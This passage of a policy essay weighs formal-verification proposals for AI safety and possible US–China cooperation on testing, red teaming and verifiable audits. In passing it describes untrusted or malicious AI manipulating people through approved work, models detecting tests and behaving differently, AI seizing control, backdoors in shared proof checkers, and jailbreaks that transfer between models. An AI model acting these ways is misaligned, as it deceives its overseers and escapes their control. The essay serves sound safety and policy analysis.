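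The dispute is clearest on machines that make DNA. Dickson argues that nobody can prove a sequence harmless without simulating its effects on a human body. In the comments on Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, one of the 2024 co-authors, answers that the machine could instead refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an authority that has judged it safe. It would then be necessary to prove only that the machine checks signatures correctly, which is feasible. People would still judge whether a sequence is harmful.

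This is a good answer for that machine, but the 2024 paper also describes a far more ambitious version. In one example, an AI system uses a model of how molecules cause disease to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies fully to that version.

Chatbots are an even harder case. In a discussion preserved in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple conceded that very capable general-purpose chatbots probably can't be safe until someone solves "ambitious value alignment", which roughly means that an AI shares human values in full. Dalrymple would instead use powerful AI only for goals that people have agreed on in advance. Joe Collman, a critic, replied that a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly through that approved work, and that this falls short of what "guaranteed safe" implies.

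### Can people model the world well enough?

Dickson's second objection is that the worst threats involve people, whom nobody can model precisely. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need data on the body's starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

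Dickson also points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified properties of its software, but not the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

This criticism is partly mistaken. Dickson takes the proposal to promise failure rates of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper limit on the probability of harm. A proof also doesn't always need a detailed simulation. In Omohundro's example of a weight on a spring, the total energy stays constant, so a short proof can show that the weight will never move beyond a certain distance, without calculating each swing.

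Omohundro also argues that engineers already build safe bridges from approximate models and design rules, and that AI could prove that a new design follows the rules. Another commenter objects that those rules work because the designer wants the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still make it collapse. That is a serious problem for a method meant to control AI systems that people don't trust. Omohundro agrees that current engineering rules would not withstand a powerful adversary, and wants proofs that cover every attack available to a stated class of adversaries, though someone would still have to describe that class correctly.

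Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply. An AI that could carry out complicated plans to seize control would need to predict the world well, so if such an AI is possible, a good enough world model should be possible too. This argument is weaker than it looks because an attacker needs to understand only one route to disaster, while the verifier's model has to cover all of them. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in weights that nobody can interpret, which would give people only a level 1 model.

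They argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that they at least write theirs down.

Researchers are trying to learn world models that are easier to check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which an agent learns a simplified model and measures how far that model departs from the original. But in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe. An error in what the system observes or remembers can still lead to a dangerous decision, and can persist when the system updates itself.

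### Can anyone find the proofs at an acceptable cost?

AI has strengthened this premise more than the others. In 2024, critics could point out that experts took years to write proofs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomed verified software written by AI but argued that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to write most of the proofs. They suggested training this AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a proof checker, so that it would have little knowledge of the outside world and little power over it.

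By late 2026 AI-written proofs are practical for real software. Anthropic and Theorem, for example, produced them for 123 libraries. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, ordinary language models had to write programs with proofs for 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean. Fonseca describes more recent work by the company Harmonic, whose AI agent fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version gives the same results.

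Dickson had predicted that AI would be a major help with serious threats only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. But Dickson also accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, and expected models and specifications to be the difficult part. Progress since then fits that view, because in the benchmark people supplied the specifications and Claude's proofs reused existing tests.

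Making proofs easier to write still doesn't let verifiers cover everything a large language model might do. The gatekeeper design partly avoids this problem, because the verifier can check each proposed action without analyzing the AI that proposed it. If an untrusted AI suggests a new schedule for a power grid, it can also supply a proof that the schedule meets the grid's limits. Faster proof writing makes this much more practical wherever people already have a good world model.

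AI can also help with models and specifications, such as by drafting them or looking for mistakes. But people still need experiments and discussion to check whether a draft fits the real world and what they want, and AI-written proofs have not made this checking much faster.

### Is the system in use the one in the proof?

Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA machine that comes with a valid proof would know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or faulty part. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect anything. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspections, which leading AI developers would be unlikely to accept.

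*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also treats this match between the verified model and the real system as part of the quality of formal evidence. To address this, Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it. A machine without its keys could no longer operate or be accepted as the approved one. Buyers would still have to trust or inspect the factory.

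Dalrymple and colleagues argue that anyone could check their proposed certificates without needing much trust. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which work partly because each side can confirm what the other does. The comparison supports Dickson, because nuclear inspectors confirm facts about real sites and materials, which is compliance checking and not formal proof. Ammann's plan is more cautious and lists as an open problem how an outsider could know that a proof is about the system in question and not another. Progress in AI-written proofs has done almost nothing to solve this problem.

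### What countries would have to agree on

Research on the idea has some international support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) included world models with formal guarantees among its topics, while noting that they remain hard to build. Accepting a particular model as the basis for approving AI systems would be a much bigger step than supporting the research.

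Countries would first have to review the world model together. They don't need to agree on every detail, because the framework allows a proof to cover a whole set of models. Suppose two countries share the power grid in the example. One believes that disturbances never exceed 0.1 hertz, while the other has more wind farms and expects up to 0.2. If they use 0.2, the verifier must prove that x + u(x) stays between −0.3 and 0.3, and both countries can accept the result. This stricter test may require more spare generators, and no useful system would pass if each country added every danger it could imagine.

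They would also have to agree on the specification, including whose interests it protects. A rule that keeps the shared grid stable could still let the controller cut off one country's customers first.

The third decision is how much risk to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues say society should ideally decide this by collective deliberation. The answer can be expressed as a risk curve, which sets how often accidents of each size may happen. For the grid, countries might tolerate one blackout per decade that affects a million people, but only one per century that affects ten million. If two countries disagree, the stricter limit satisfies both countries' safety requirements, but a country that badly needs the technology may find the delay unacceptable. Ammann's programme has asked researchers to study bargaining methods for such cases, including when people's attitudes to risk are only partly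 known.

Even a single country can find it difficult to define harms and acceptable risks. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the need to do so first in its list of ten gaps in AI regulation, in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026).

Secrecy would make a joint review harder. An enemy could use a detailed model of a power grid to find which failures would cause a blackout, and a model of how molecules cause disease could help someone design a weapon. Ammann suggests adapting zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Such proofs could hide the details of a controller, but the other country would still need to see enough of the world model to judge whether it was realistic.

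The model would also go out of date as countries built new power stations or people changed their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passed again. Countries could jointly review the model and the limits before each renewal.

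## What the United States and China could share

The United States and China compete over AI and do not trust each other, so an exchange between them has to be useful and safe for each side even if the other acts in bad faith. The closest precedent is the Cold War's Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in August and September 1988. "Verification" there meant checking compliance, not formal proof.

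### The nuclear tests of 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither side had ratified it by 1988. Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan all maintained that distant instruments could not show for certain whether a Soviet test exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

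The two governments also disagreed about how to measure a blast. As the Los Angeles Times (1987) explains, the Soviet Union wanted to record earth tremors from many miles away. The United States preferred CORRTEX, which needs an electrical cable buried within 10 or 15 yards of the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. A bigger explosion crushes it faster. In December 1987 the governments agreed to try the methods on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons.

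Each side let the other see a great deal. The Soviet Union allowed American military transport planes to fly thousands of miles over its territory and invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig. One shipment of CORRTEX equipment weighed 130,000 pounds, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. In Nevada, seven leading Soviet scientists sat in the control room while the United States set off a bomb. Siegfried Hecker, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, worried that the bomb would fizzle in front of them and cast doubt on the American deterrent, according to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever*. The test cost $25 million and was held only to demonstrate the monitoring equipment, the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set* reports.

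The instruments measured the size of the explosion, so both sides could keep their bomb designs secret. On the day of the second test, Reagan said in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988) that the experiments had shown CORRTEX, the American method, to be effective and non-intrusive. He was promoting that method, and nobody could have studied the results fully by then. But the experiment did achieve its purpose. The two sides agreed on how to check the treaty, and it came into force in 1990, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The experiment also began a period of cooperation between American and Soviet weapons scientists.

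The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The size of an explosion is a single number, and the treaty had already set a limit for it, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Some models can detect a test and behave differently, which a bomb cannot do. A bomb is also destroyed in the test, whereas a tester who receives a model's weights can copy them. Large underground explosions shake the ground thousands of miles away, but a foreign country might not detect the training of a model.

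The most important difference for sharing is that some methods for testing AI models also make the models more capable, whereas CORRTEX did not help the Soviet Union build better bombs.

### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues give a more direct guide to AI. They name four risks that a government might see in working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
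- It could help the rival more than it helps the government's own side.
- It could expose other secrets that matter to national security, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give the rival a way to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Safety research has advanced capabilities before. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety method that also improves performance. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that people prefer.

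They discuss evaluations in general, including red teaming, and mention formal proofs only briefly. The table applies their four risks to the two methods and extends their reasoning where necessary.

| Risk | Red teaming | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing dangerous capabilities | Low, though developers may train models to do well on a difficult shared test | Low when both sides already know the property, higher if the analysis reveals something new about a model |
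| Helping the rival more | High for methods that draw out a model's full abilities | Low for formats and proof checkers, higher for a leading AI system that writes proofs |
| Exposing secrets | High for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, low for bias or false statements | Low for public software, high if a recipient needs secret weights or a military specification |
| Opening a way to do harm | Testers could misuse their access or reuse successful attacks | A backdoor in a shared checker could make it accept false proofs, and a failed proof can reveal a bug that attackers could use |

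Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification mechanisms and protocols are easier to cooperate on than evaluations or shared infrastructure. A verification mechanism usually confirms a claim that one side has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. The parties can also limit what the mechanism reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A protocol, such as a standard for reporting AI incidents, mostly records what both sides already know.

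A joint evaluation is riskier because it is meant to discover something new. Testing whether a model can attack a power station may require detailed knowledge of power stations and privileged access to the model. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise governments against joint evaluations, but they would choose the subjects carefully.

Their favourable verdict on verification means that joint research would carry little risk. It is not an endorsement of formal proofs, because the category also includes compliance checking and ways to identify AI-generated images and text, and they call formal methods for AI "severely underdeveloped". They did not assess how useful cooperation in each area would be.

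They wrote in April 2025, before AI made it much cheaper to write proofs about ordinary software. That progress has made cooperation on formal verification more useful but has also increased one of the risks. Claude found hundreds of bugs while trying to prove that 123 libraries would not crash. If two rivals did this work together, each would learn about flaws in software the other uses, and either could exploit them before people installed the fixes.

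None of the listed co-authors works at a Chinese institution, so the paper is better evidence of what Western researchers would accept than of what China would accept.

### Three proposals

**A common format for specifications** is the proposal that does best on all four risks. The two countries could write specifications in the same language, and each could keep its sensitive ones to itself. An American laboratory could then publish a proof that an open-source monitoring program records every action an agent takes, and a Chinese laboratory could check it with its own software. If each side wrote its own proof checker, a backdoor in one would not affect the other.

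Neural-network verifiers already share a format, VNN-LIB, and researchers at Tsinghua University have helped supply problems for the yearly competition that uses it. ISO and IEC, whose members include the United States and China, could provide a forum for developing a broader format.

Countries sometimes use standards to help their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite a world trade agreement that requires countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones. They say this has given Chinese actors a pretext to impose on foreign companies standards that those actors had largely pushed through a UN telecommunications body. But they consider such misuse an exception, and the main standards bodies still work well.

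The benefits would be modest at first. A shared format would help with small neural networks and the software around large models, but there is still no definition of a harmful answer, and a shared format can't provide one.

The United States and China could jointly red team an openly released model. Both could download the same weights, so neither would need access to the other's computers. They could test for non-military harms such as fraud, bias or encouragement of self-harm. They would first have to agree on the exact version of the model, the number of attempts and the rules for judging answers. Each team would then attack the model in its own country and exchange logs with the other.

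Suppose the American team succeeds on 12% of its targets and the Chinese team on 30%. The teams might learn from the logs that the Chinese team found a better attack, that the model is easier to attack in Mandarin, or that one team's judge is stricter. The network of government institutes has already traced such differences between its members' results.

People in both countries have a practical interest in the results, because open models cross borders easily. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council about an attack on the company by OpenAI's models in summer 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that when Hugging Face's team tried to use closed American models for defence, the models' safeguards blocked it, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

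The restriction to non-military harms only partly protects against misuse, because a jailbreak that gets a model to help with fraud may also get it to help with weapons, and may work on other models too. The teams would need to agree beforehand to withhold the wording of any general jailbreak and warn the developers whose models it affects.

The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as harm. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which American testers would not accept as a safety rule. Testing whether models assist with fraud would be a better place to start. Testing one American and one Chinese model would make it harder for either government to present the exercise as exposing flaws in the other's products.

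**Shared methods for drawing out a model's full abilities.** Testers need these methods, called elicitation, because a poor prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless. This is the weakest proposal because a method that improves a model's test score can often improve the product too, so the country with the better methods would give away part of its lead. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which made models much better at many tasks and which developers of some reasoning models now build into their instructions.

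An agreement to limit dangerous models would still have to deal with differences in elicitation, which is how testers draw out what a model can do. Suppose the two countries agree not to release any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking problems. American testers get a model to solve 60%, but Chinese testers get only 45% from the same model. The agreement would then bar the model's release in the United States but allow it in China, even though both countries tested it honestly.

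The United States and China could limit sharing to methods that are already public, and report how much time and computing power they spent on each test. This would narrow the gap between their results but not close it, because each side would probably keep its best methods secret.

### Checking an agreement without revealing the model

A government that receives a rival's test results needs a way to check them. Bucknall and colleagues include "verifiable audits," whose results others can confirm, among the areas for cooperation.

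Such an audit could work in three steps. The developer first publishes a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. It then runs the agreed test in secure hardware, or produces a zero-knowledge proof of the result. Finally, the other side checks that the model with that fingerprint got the reported score, without seeing the weights. This is currently much harder for large models than for small ones.

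The audit would not show that the test was good, that the developer uses the same model in its products, or that the developer has no other models.

A broader system would have to cover those gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country's declared models came from the training it described and that the models' test results are correct. They would also have to confirm that no undeclared work takes place in known data centres and that the country has no hidden ones.

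Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

The layers are supposed to be largely independent, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them. If six fully independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance of escaping all six would be 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. In practice, a state that can intimidate whistleblowers can also coach its staff for interviews, so the real chance of escaping would be higher.

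States could fairly soon start using the layers that rely on people, but it is unclear how well those layers would work. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they recommend red teaming the designs. They also warn that the system itself could leak secrets or concentrate power.

### What the two governments have agreed

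American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed.

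In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the first meeting might settle a few basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model.

The Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the talks took place in New York that September, as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. Neither runs an organisation that tests AI models, so an exchange of testing methods would have to involve other people.

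At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They did not say who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what a government should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They would need a shared definition of an incident before they could rely on the channel. For example, if an AI agent accidentally broke into a foreign network, a late or vague warning could make the other government think it was under attack.

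On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing. The next round was due in November, but the governments had not announced a date by the 17th.

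Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work in practice. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

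Meanwhile, both governments are moving to restrict access to AI technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that China has proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, though its ministries say they will allow normal international exchanges.

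The two countries are also building separate institutions. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The United States belongs to the network of government institutes that test models together, and China does not. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes this split. If each group develops its own tests, a developer could pass one group's tests and fail the other's, and neither would know why.

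Experts in both countries recommend starting small. A Chinese scholar quoted by AI Safety in China suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation and discussions about terminology, and calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow them.

### The security case against cooperation

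Some American officials see China's progress as the main danger. In June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In November he said American companies' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On this view, helping China make its models safer could leave the United States worse off if it also made them more capable.

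This is a strong argument against sharing elicitation methods or the weights of secret models, but a much weaker one against sharing a common format or a test of a model that anyone can download, because these give China little that it doesn't already have. A lead also gives the United States little protection against a criminal who uses an open Chinese model, or against an accident in a Chinese laboratory. Bessent supports keeping the lead and also runs the American side of the dialogue, so the two are compatible.

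Another objection is that safety rules would slow down whichever country obeys them. Baker and colleagues quote a US legislator who feared that overly aggressive regulation would mean "ceding ground to China". They find the same worry in China, where some people argue that failing to develop AI is the greatest threat to security. Reliable compliance checking would help, but it does not exist yet. The objection therefore still applies to binding limits on development, but not to exchanging test results, which does not require either country to slow down.

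In September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He later wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. American prosecutors can act against companies in the United States, but they have little power over a developer in China. Exchanging warnings or testing methods would not put American companies under foreign control.

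Some of China's partners suspect that safety is an excuse to hold them back. Pakistan, a founding member of the new Chinese-led organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". American chip restrictions make this suspicion harder to dispel. The two governments could work together on formats and open models without settling the dispute over chips, although either could still cancel the work in protest.

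The safest things to share are of limited use against the worst dangers. A joint study of fraud would reveal little about whether a secret model can help build a biological weapon, and politicians could use it to claim more progress than they had made. The 1988 experiment avoided this problem because the scientists measured exactly what the treaty limited. A joint red team could at least publish a list of the dangers it did not test.

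Even some people who want the United States to stay ahead see a need to check compliance with international agreements. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines a government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and says it is essential to stop autocratic states from using such AI to dominate the world. The plan includes a team to develop ways of checking international agreements, and recommends working with other countries on standards for doing so. If the project found that it could not build such a system safely, the United States might want to stop, and it would need a way to confirm that China had stopped too.
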